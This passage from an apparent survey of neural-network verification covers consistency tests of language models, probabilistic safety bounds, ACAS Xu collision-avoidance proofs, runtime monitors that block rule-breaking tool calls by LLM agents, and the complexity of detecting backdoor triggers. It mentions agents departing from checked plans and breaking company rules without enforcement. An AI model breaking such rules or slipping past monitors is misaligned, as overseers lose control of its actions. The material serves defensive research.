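| Italian | 65.9% | 74.1% |

How the triples were selected probably explains part of these high rates. Three random words are rarely synonyms, so many triples will have passed the filter only because the model had already made a mistake. Manino's lecture gives the example of "arrangement", "symmetrical" and "together", none of which are synonyms. Synonymy is also not strictly transitive, since "hard" can mean "difficult" or "solid", but "difficult" does not mean "solid". CheckList includes a similar test on questions, where two duplicates of the same question must also be duplicates of each other. BERT failed it in 9.7% of cases and RoBERTa in 8.5%.

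### False alarms

A violation proves an inconsistency only if the relation is valid for the texts in question. Replacing words with synonyms can easily make it invalid by changing a sentence's meaning. Another example in Manino's lecture changes "The cat sat on the mat" to "The pet stood onto the mat", which describes a different posture and might refer to a dog.

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 earlier studies and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, an open model. About 18% of some 561,000 tests ended in a violation. They checked 937 violations by hand and found that only around 60% were real. If that share held for all the violations, the true failure rate would be about 11%. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool used in the experiment, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

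Some relations are much more dependable than others. If a text says that Anna is Ben's mother, a model that labels Anna as Ben's parent should label Ben as Anna's child when the tester swaps the two names. The three models failed this kind of relation in 80% of tests, and Cho and colleagues list it among those with few false alarms.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) traces the problem to the source of the relations, which testers usually guess, mine from data or crowdsource from volunteers. Optimisation is an exception because some relations can be proved mathematically. For instance, loosening a budget limit cannot make the best achievable plan worse. No such proof exists for English paraphrases, so testers also check their meaning. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) counts a changed prediction as a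 verified failure only if the altered text passes an automatic check, and compares that check with human judgements.

### Current language models

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent test of paraphrases. It covers 13 models, the newest of which, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, date from April 2025. The team had a language model reword questions about facts and mathematics, then discarded any version that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. They ran the tested models without random sampling, so that only the wording could change the answer.

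Accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. Up to 47% of the sets of equivalent questions produced conflicting results. Results on factual questions could be "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so some conflicts don't involve a correct answer. GPT-3.5 got fewer than 10% of the questions in one factual test right, so at least a quarter of its mismatches, which occurred on 21.8% of questions, must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

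Human judges agreed that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases preserved the question's exact meaning. But if each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of changing the question, a set of five has a 23% chance of containing at least one that does. Still, Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

Newer models look more consistent in two small tests. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave both paraphrases in a pair the same moral verdict for at least nine of ten pairs. With so few pairs, the true rates could be about 20 percentage points lower. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports average similarity scores between 0.93 and 0.97 for answers to 15 questions about bird flu, across repeated runs and rewordings. Two long answers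 can have a high similarity score and still contradict each other on an important point.

Typing errors still make language models less accurate. *Brittlebench* (2026) finds that even the largest models it tested lose several points of accuracy when text contains typos and spacing changes, and that commercial models lose about as much as open ones. It ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may understate what the model can do. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapped letters reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, from 90% to 70% on 100 mathematics problems. Accuracy on clean text poorly predicts how much a model will lose to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models that sort users' requests by purpose. The model with the highest accuracy on clean text lost almost nine times as many points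 from typos as a newer model from the same family.

Wording also affects the newest models on open-ended tasks. In *AlienBench* (2026), models invent an extraterrestrial creature and receive a score for how unusual it is. Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 depending on the wording of the request, and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. The average for each rewording comes from only ten answers, and the wordings are not quite equivalent, since one refers to a creature that "evolved". Some variation is also welcome in creative work.

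Transitivity has become important because developers use language models to compare answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) counts a violation when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. A judge that chose at random between each pair would violate transitivity in 25% of triples.

Random noise could cause some cycles even in a model with a fixed preference ordering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this explanation. Let p(A, B) be the probability that the model prefers A to B. If a single ordering with noise explains the choices, and both p(A, B) and p(B, C) are at least one half, then p(A, C) must be at least as large as both. Every model and dataset showed more violations of this rule than noise could explain.

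A model that allows ties can reasonably violate transitivity by rating A and B equally good, and B and C equally good, but A clearly better than C. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) accepts such cases as legitimate and finds that larger models generally produce fewer non-transitive triples. But Gemma 3 4B, a small model with many non-transitive triples, matched teachers' rankings of texts about as well as GPT-5.4 nano, which was much more consistent.

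### Certificates over families of prompts

Tests on chosen prompts do not show how often a model fails on others. Evaluators can instead define a family of prompts, test the model on a random sample and calculate a confidence interval for its failure rate, as the bias certificates described earlier do. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a language for describing such families. The user arranges topics, questions or scenes in a graph and specifies how to draw random parts of it and turn them into prompts. For example, a random path through related questions can become a conversation with several turns.

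If 5 of 100 prompts drawn at random from a family lead to a bad answer, the failure rate for the whole family is between 1.6% and 11.3% with 95% confidence. Chaudhary and colleagues applied the method to Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, in simulated driving scenes. Its answers were incorrect or unsafe at least 90% of the time for right turns in rain. Qwen3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to extract it.

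Sampling works less well for rare harms. If 1,000 answers contain nothing harmful, the 95% interval for the harm rate runs from 0 to 0.37%. That interval includes a rate of one in 10,000, which would produce about 100 harmful answers in a million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a lower bound of zero is trivial and that raising it can take an enormous number of samples.

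*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model answers a given prompt safely, instead of sampling answers. The verifier builds a tree of possible answers, token by token, and always extends the most probable unfinished one. A fixed program, such as a search for a private address, checks each finished answer. Suppose the safe answers found so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the unsafe ones 0.05. The other 0.25 is unexplored, so the probability of a safe answer lies between 0.70 and 0.95.

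If a prompt counts as risky when this probability is below 0.99, the verifier has already proved this one risky. Proving a prompt safe is much harder, because the verifier has to find safe answers whose probabilities total at least 99%, whereas unsafe answers totalling just over 1% are enough to prove it risky. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language. Their method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based verifier, with less computation.

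They also combined the two approaches by drawing prompts at random and bounding the answers to each. For every model and task, at least 42% of the prompts in an adversarial family were risky, with 95% confidence. Like a bias certificate, this figure depends on the program that checks the answers. It also applies only to random draws from one family, while an attacker can pick the worst prompt in that family or write a new one.

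## Component and system: networks for aircraft collision avoidance

A network's output does harm only through what people or machines do with it. When a network gives steering advice for an aircraft, engineers can use the equations of flight to work out whether that advice leads to a collision. They can't do a similar analysis for a chatbot, because nobody can list everything a reader might do with its answer.

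The usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and tells the drone whether to turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for many situations and stored it in a table. The table took up 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. An early prototype of these networks became a standard test for verifiers.

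### Requirements with numbers

Each network has 300 ReLUs and receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs. That network scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to either side. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

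Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that approaches head-on. Its precondition is that

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away;
- it lies within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians (178 degrees);
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

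The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the network must advise a turn.

The verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. While it searches for a counterexample, it lets a candidate temporarily break the ReLU equations and then repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when repeated repairs fail. Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks that the property covers, in just under eight hours altogether. It also proved five other properties for every network they cover. The remaining four had mixed results:

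| Property | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, timeout for 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| 7 | If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | timeout for the only network covered |
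| 8 | If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | refuted for the only network covered |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. They concluded that property 2 was too strict, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which is acceptable when the intruder is more than ten miles away.

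Requirements like these, which state the right answer, are rare for neural networks. The inputs of ACAS Xu are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe a head-on approach with a few inequalities. Engineers can also compare the network's answers with the original table, which avoids the specification paradox. Networks that process camera images have neither advantage. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to specify a network that imitates human perception, but they point out that engineers can often specify the whole machine precisely, as with the car that must keep its distance from obstacles.

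### From advice to flight paths

A network can be proved to satisfy Property 3 and still not keep the aircraft safe. The aircraft in the property's precondition approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone sideways by about 22 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. Engineers count this as a near mid-air collision.

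In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with a model of the two aircraft to find out whether the advice prevents collisions. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows new advice every second, exactly and without delay. The aircraft start each encounter more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. An encounter is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

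The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the networks, which then behave like a finite table. It works backwards from the collisions:

1. It divides all unsafe situations into small cells.
2. For each cell, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and runs the networks to check which of those situations would have produced the necessary advice.
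3. It repeats this step until no earlier situation remains or the aircraft are back at their starting distance.

If no cell leads back to a starting position, the system with rounding is safe. If one does, the method replays the encounter without rounding. If the replay doesn't end in a collision, the method tries again with a finer grid.

The coarsest grid had about 1.27 million cells, and the search usually found a collision in the original system within a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder came up behind a slow drone that was already moving out of its path, and the system's advice turned the drone back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The switch came as the intruder passed directly behind the drone, where the input for the intruder's direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran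 suspect that this jump caused the collision.

Many of the collisions involved slow drones, so the researchers tried limiting the speeds. They proved that the rounded system was safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took about 32 minutes. The rounded system was unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the original system had a collision at 964 feet per second.

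Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, they found about one collision in 21 million encounters. Even in 150 million simulations at the same altitude, the fastest drone that collided was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

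The result concerns an early prototype of the networks, so it does not show that the original table or later versions of the system are unsafe. It also does not estimate how often collisions would happen in real traffic. Evaluators usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the encounter with the intruder from behind.

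The failures are more serious because they occur even when sensors are assumed to be perfect and the intruder predictable. The same assumptions weaken the proof for fast drones, since real sensors make errors and real intruders turn. That proof also covers only the version with rounding.

Proving more properties of the individual networks would not necessarily show that the system is safe. Suppose every network had to advise a turn whenever an intruder was ahead. Networks that advised left and right in alternate seconds would satisfy this rule, but the drone would fly almost straight on. Conversely, 35 networks violated property 2 without creating a danger. Proving a property of a component helps establish the system's safety only if someone also shows how the component's outputs affect what happens next.

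### Safety and liveness

Requirements on a whole system usually concern a sequence of events, called a trace, and fall into two main types. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, for example that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a drone reaches its destination.

This use of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) defines a safety property as one for which every violating trace has a beginning that already makes the violation permanent. For example, once two aircraft have come too close, no later event can undo it. By contrast, any unfinished trace could still satisfy a liveness property, just as a drone that has circled for three hours could still land at its destination.

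Most systems need both types. A drone that never takes off satisfies every rule against collisions but doesn't reach its destination, and one that flies straight there may hit something on the way.

The distinction also determines what a monitor can enforce while a system runs. It can block the step that would violate a safety property, but when a system fails to do something, there is no step to block. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a software agent that handles security alerts and must eventually close every incident ticket it opens:

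always (ticket open implies eventually (ticket closed)).

A ticket left open is a violation only once the agent's session ends, so a monitor cannot detect the failure before then. A verifier that examines the agent's plan beforehand can reject any plan that leaves the ticket open.

### Rules for software agents

An agent of this kind is a language model that can call tools, for example to read a database or issue a refund. Nobody can verify the model itself, but every call passes through ordinary software that can check it, so developers can write rules about which calls the agent may make and in which order. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, a shop's agent must confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer.

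He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, check such rules both before and during the agent's work. One of their rules for an airline is

for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and confirmed that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it.

The agent first writes a plan as a diagram of steps and branches. A verifier checks that every path through the plan follows the rules and that the plan cannot get stuck. If the check fails, the agent revises the plan, up to eight times. As the agent works, a monitor checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then use the plan to find another way to finish the task.

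He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks with four language models. The table shows results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6. The last three columns count only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Tasks | Rules | Completed without enforcement, violations allowed | No enforcement | Best of three other enforcement tools | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 24 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
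| Retail (114) | 33 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents (43) | 41 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

With Soteria, none of the four models broke a rule in any task. The best other method avoided violations in 93% of tasks. On the airline and retail tasks, the plans helped the agent complete far more of its work. On files and documents, however, the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was free to break the rules. Planning also raised the average cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80.

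The experiment measured violations with the same rules that the monitor enforced, which makes the perfect score less surprising. With plan checking but no monitor, two weaker models followed the rules in only 80% and 58% of the airline tasks, partly because an agent can depart from its plan.

One rule for the file tasks, a liveness property, requires the agent to read a file back after writing it to confirm the result. The verifier checks that every path to a successful finish includes this step, and the system checks at the end that the agent has done it.

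The guarantee depends on the rules being correct and complete. He and colleagues had a language model translate each company policy into formulas and then checked them by hand, which took a few hours per set of tasks. When they later examined the results, they still found wrong and missing rules, which they had to correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also describes the guarantees of such monitors as conditional on a correct policy.

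Rules that are too general also block harmless work. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), the generic rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs. Rules about tool calls do not cover what the agent writes, so an airline's agent could follow all 24 rules and still give a passenger false information about a visa.

### Can proofs make AI safe?

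Some researchers want to extend such guarantees to the most powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Bak and Tran's analysis has the same structure, with the equations of flight as the world model and the 500-foot limit as the specification.

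Critics doubt that this can work for the harms people fear most. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verifiers. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that it matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong and why.

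The talk criticizes a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so nobody could write an adequate world model for such a proof. Even a perfect proof about a machine's design does not show that the machine in a particular laboratory was built to that design. For misinformation, no condition on a network's inputs and outputs can rule out the harm, because a true sentence can mislead when someone quotes it out of context.

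Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to be one method among several, and criticizes claims that it could solve most of the problem.

The proponents' best reply is that testing also depends on a world model, though an unstated one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without an accident. This suggests a low accident rate only if future traffic resembles the traffic in the test. If other drivers learn that the car always gives way and drive more aggressively around it, the estimate no longer holds. An explicit world model would contain an assumption about other drivers, which critics could examine and engineers could replace with a more cautious one.

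Their guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and it can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, even though engineers had no perfect model of wind or steel.

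Narrower specifications answer part of the objection about DNA. A machine doesn't need a model of the human body to reject every sequence on a list of known pathogens. This would not stop a new pathogen, but it would remove some of the danger.

The size of language models is also less of an obstacle if the verifier checks proposed actions instead of the model's weights, as Soteria does. In 2024, the Safeguarded AI programme of ARIA, a British research funding agency, set out to show that such "gatekeepers" could make frontier AI useful in safety-critical work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* revises that plan, partly because of the pace of progress in AI. Vilkinsons (2026), whose company takes part in the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA has redirected money set aside for training frontier models to work well with verifiers. ARIA no longer considers that training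 necessary for using the programme's mathematical tools.

The accuracy of world models remains the hardest problem. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety, because errors at any stage, from observation to control, can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) gives a more optimistic view, citing methods for learning world models with measurable error. But a model's error may be larger in new conditions than in the familiar ones where it was measured.

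Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a cautious world model that allows for more than will actually happen. This approach has limits in collision avoidance. If the intruder is faster than the drone and may fly any course, it can always force a collision, so safety cannot be proved. If the model assumes the intruder flies straight, a proof is possible but does not cover most of what pilots do. A compromise is to assign each course a probability based on records of past flights, but future traffic may differ. An airline's booking agent is a much easier case, because it can cancel a reservation only through a call that the monitor can block.

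## How hard each property is to state and to check

An airline's rule about cancelling reservations takes one line to write, and a monitor can check it at every call. Few of the properties in the earlier sections are as easy to both state and check. For each property, the table lists what someone must supply before a check can start, how many runs the property compares, its pattern of "for all" and "there exists", and the guarantees used in practice.

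| Property | What someone must supply | Runs compared | Pattern | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | an input, a norm and a radius | one, with a fixed answer | for all nearby inputs | proof; statistical certificate for large networks |
| Monotonicity | the inputs that matter and their directions | two | for all ordered pairs | proof, or a design that is always monotone |
| Equivalence | a second network and a tolerance | two, one per network | for all inputs | proof for small networks; statistical test for language models |
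| Stability | equations for the machine and a region | each step with the next | there exists a Lyapunov function such that, for all states, it falls | proof that depends on the equations |
| Group fairness | a protected attribute and a population model | rates over whole groups | comparison of probabilities | estimate; exact proof for small networks |
| Dependency fairness | a protected attribute | one per value of the attribute | for all people | proof for small networks |
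| Individual fairness | a measure of how much people differ | two | for all pairs | Lipschitz bound |
| Differential privacy | a training procedure, a unit of data, ε and δ | two distributions of training results | for all neighbouring datasets and all sets of results | proof about the procedure |
| No backdoor | a family of triggers, a target and a success rate | many, with the same trigger | for all triggers, the success rate is too low | proof with a small chance of error for small networks; tests for language models |
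| Relations between texts | a change of wording with a known effect | two or more | for all texts | tests and estimates |

Teuber and colleagues call equivalence comparatively easy to formalise. Individual fairness and stability take far more work, because they depend on judgements about people or a machine. A verifier cannot check these judgements, so a mistake in one of them can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

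The precondition is often the hardest part to write. It should cover the inputs that the network will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. Developers usually approximate it with small regions around the training examples. Properties that cover every possible input avoid this problem but also apply to inputs that will never occur, such as images of pure noise.

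### NP, co-NP and the level above

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by how quickly the time needed to answer them grows with the size of the question. A question is in the class P if some program always answers it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. It is in NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check that quickly. The question "Does the bank approve anyone with a debt of 2 or more?" is in NP. An applicant with income 4 and debt 2 is evidence for "yes", because one run of the loan network gives a score of 1.5 and confirms the approval. Finding such an applicant may still take very long.

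A question is in co-NP if every "no" has short evidence. "Does the bank refuse everyone with a debt of 2 or more?" is in co-NP, because a single accepted applicant with such a debt shows that the answer is "no". A "yes" requires an argument about all applicants, and no known method keeps this argument short for every network. Most verification questions have this form.

A problem is complete for its class if a program can quickly translate any other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one co-NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP and co-NP quickly, which most researchers believe is impossible. This hardness applies to the worst case. Although ordinary verification of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the regular instances in the 2026 competition.

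Another question is whether any single trigger works on every input. Such a trigger is again short evidence for a "yes", but checking that it works on every input is a co-NP problem. Questions of the form "there exists ... such that for all ..." belong to Σ2P, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Those of the form "for all ... there exists ..." belong to the complementary class, Π2P. Each further switch between "there exists" and "for all" moves the question up one level.

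Wurm classified a range of such questions for ReLU networks in September 2026:

| Question | Pattern | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Do the outputs stay within given limits? | for all x | co-NP-complete |
| Are two networks exactly equivalent? | for all x | co-NP-complete |
| Is the network monotone, or counterfactually fair? | for all x and x′ | co-NP-complete |
| Is the output independent of a secret input? | for all x and x′ | co-NP-complete |
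| Is there a trigger, with pixel values from a finite list, that works on every input? | there exists a trigger, for all x | Σ2P-complete |
| Can a small change fool the network at every input? | for all x, there exists a change | in Π2P |
| Can small faults in the weights cause an unsafe output? | there exist weights and x | outside this hierarchy, as far as anyone knows |

Wurm uses "counterfactually fair" in a narrower sense than Kusner does. Wurm's definition changes the protected input by a fixed formula, with no causal model, so the condition is closer to dependency fairness. Other versions of equivalence are equally hard to check. Researchers already knew that equivalence within a tolerance is co-NP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for top-1 equivalence.

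### Why the pattern decides the level

A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies the condition

(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

A network can be written as a list of such conditions plus the linear equations between its layers, with the weights as constants. The list grows in proportion to the size of the network. A property adds the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" in front of the list. In 1985 Sontag proved that statements of this kind, about adding and comparing real numbers, are complete for the level of the polynomial hierarchy that matches their number of alternating blocks of quantifiers. Wurm can therefore read an upper limit on a property's difficulty from its pattern of quantifiers. Monotonicity needs two copies of the network, but "for all x and x′" is still a single block, so the level stays the same.

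The evidence for a violation can be a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once this pattern is fixed, every condition is linear, and a program can quickly determine whether a violation exists for that pattern. The loan network has only four on-off patterns, but an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

This shows only that the problems are no harder than their level. To show that they are just as hard, Wurm turns logical puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of m clauses such as "A or B or not C", and deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them is a standard NP-complete problem. Wurm's network takes 1 for true and 0 for false, and outputs the number of satisfied clauses. Inputs between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the best choice of true and false. Subtracting m − 1 and applying ReLU gives a network h that is positive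 somewhere only if the puzzle has a solution. Proving that h is equivalent to the constant 0 is therefore as hard as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

The argument for monotonicity adds one more input, t, between 0 and 1, and makes the output ReLU(h − t). This output falls as t rises wherever h is positive, and is always 0 if h is 0 everywhere. A checker that can tell whether the output ever falls as t rises would therefore also solve the puzzle.

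For triggers, the attacker chooses some of the truth values and the rest of the image supplies the others. The proof works only if pixels are restricted to a finite list of values. If a trigger pixel could be 0.5, both "A" and "not A" would evaluate to false in Wurm's network. The clause "A or not A", which is always true, would then evaluate to false, and a network without any realisable trigger would appear to have one. Many practical search methods treat pixels as continuous, which Wurm suggests may explain the spurious triggers they report. Whether the continuous version is also Σ2P-complete is an open problem.

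Unless the hierarchy collapses, no method can always settle the trigger question with a number of robustness checks that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Pham and Sun's method stays on the lower level because it checks only whether some patch works on K sampled images. Since the images are fixed, "there exists" is the only quantifier left in the question. The result has a small chance of error, and it is a weaker claim because it covers a success rate instead of every input.

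### Faulty weights and secret inputs

Radiation, deliberate attacks on memory or imprecise analog chips can alter a network's weights. A developer may want a proof that no fault below a certain size makes the output unsafe. The weights are then unknowns too, and the conditions are no longer linear because each layer multiplies unknown weights by unknown values from the layer before.

Wurm shows that finding such a fault is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem at least as hard as everything in NP and probably harder. The result holds even for networks without ReLUs, for which ordinary verification questions are in P, and even when the permitted faults are very small. The proof uses weights that appear in two places, as they do in convolutional networks. It is unknown how hard finding a fault is when each weight appears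 only once.

When an input is secret, checking exact non-interference is co-NP-complete. For trained networks, Wurm prefers a looser condition, output indistinguishability, which requires every input in one group to have a counterpart in a second group. This "for all, there exists" pattern puts the condition in Π2P, so the more useful property is apparently harder to check.

Comparing groups causes this jump, while a tolerance alone does not. Suppose a bank requires that changing only an applicant's secret debt never moves the score by more than d. This condition has a single "for all" block, so by Wurm's argument it remains in co-NP. It may still be too strict, because one unusual applicant can violate it.

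### Properties that involve counting

Demographic parity compares proportions, so a single counterexample cannot show that it fails. Wurm lists the counting versions of these problems, including demographic parity, as unstudied and expects the simpler ones to be complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions that can each be checked in polynomial time.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the inputs that violate an ordinary property is #P-complete when inputs lie on a finite grid. Its exact method splits the input region much as FairQuant does, and adds up the parts where every input violates the property. In a small example with two input variables, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points (87.7%) violate the property. For larger networks, the paper estimates this share with a randomised method that has a known chance of error.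 Checking demographic parity requires such a share for each group, weighted by the population model.

To verify that a randomised program is differentially private, a checker has to compare two probabilities for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every result, and computing each probability requires counting sequences of coin tosses. *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* (Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser, 2019) shows that, for programs without loops and with δ = 0, this problem is complete for coNP^#P, a class that contains the entire polynomial hierarchy. Even approximating such a program's ε is NP-hard. *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (Bun, Gaboardi and Glinskih, 2023) allows loops but restricts variables to true or false. The problem is then complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial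 memory, though possibly only in a very long time. For programs in general, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program.

Developers avoid this difficulty by choosing the training procedure themselves. For DP-SGD, someone proves that each step is private once gradients are clipped and noise is added, and an algorithm called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy losses. Calculating the tightest possible total exactly is #P-complete, but Gaboardi and colleagues note that Murtagh and Vadhan found a fast way to approximate it. The proof applies to every model the procedure produces, so nobody has to repeat it for each one.

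### Stability over an unlimited time

Stability concerns an unlimited number of steps, which can make it undecidable even for simple machines. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proves that it is undecidable whether a linear system with a ReLU controller settles from every starting state. The proof relies on two ReLUs being able to compute the clip function, as in the controller with one input. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that it is also undecidable whether such a system ever reaches a given set of states. A network with six hidden layers and three inputs and outputs is enough to make this undecidable, even if the machine itself does nothing.

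Stability can be hard to check even without a neural network. In 1976 the mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm could decide stability for systems described by polynomials. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether every such system settles from every starting state, even when the polynomials have degree three. A computer has checked the proof of their main theorem. For the systems they study, an algorithm can confirm that a stable system is stable by searching through increasingly complicated Lyapunov functions until it finds one. If the system is unstable, the search never ends.

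An undecidable problem can have many solvable cases. Korda also gives a method that searches for Lyapunov functions, and demonstrates it on systems with up to 50 variables and networks with up to 30 layers. Limiting the region also helps. Checking that a proposed Lyapunov function decreases at each step within a box is an ordinary "for all" question. *Hyperlyve* (2026) likewise considers stability only within a bounded region.

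### What specification languages can express

A property must be written in a language that the verifier can parse. The competition's standard language, VNN-LIB, has mainly been used for local robustness. A version 1.0 file sets constraints on the inputs and outputs of one network, which is stored in a separate file. Together, the constraints describe a violation of the property. For example, to check that the bank approves nobody with a debt of 3 or more, the user describes an applicant with a debt between 3 and 4 and a score of at least 1. The property holds if the verifier proves that no such applicant exists.

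The format cannot refer to a whole image at once, so a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. It also cannot refer to two networks, or to two runs of one network, so users have to merge the copies into a product network before verification. The merged file is no longer the one the developer deploys, and the verifier cannot easily detect that both halves are the same.

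Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, remove these restrictions. For the monotonicity of the loan network, a user can now declare the network twice, mark the second as equal to the first, and ask for two applicants with

income₁ ≤ income₂, debt₁ = debt₂ and score₁ > score₂.

The verifier could return incomes of 3 and 4 with a debt of 4. For a quantised copy, the user can instead declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights. Either declaration lets a verifier reuse one network's bounds for the other. The new version also gives every statement a precise meaning, which Roy and colleagues checked with a proof assistant.

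A user can now also specify a number type, such as 32-bit arithmetic or "real", which lets the verifier ignore rounding. A proof that uses "real" may not hold for the deployed program, but the option keeps existing tools usable and makes the assumption visible in the file.

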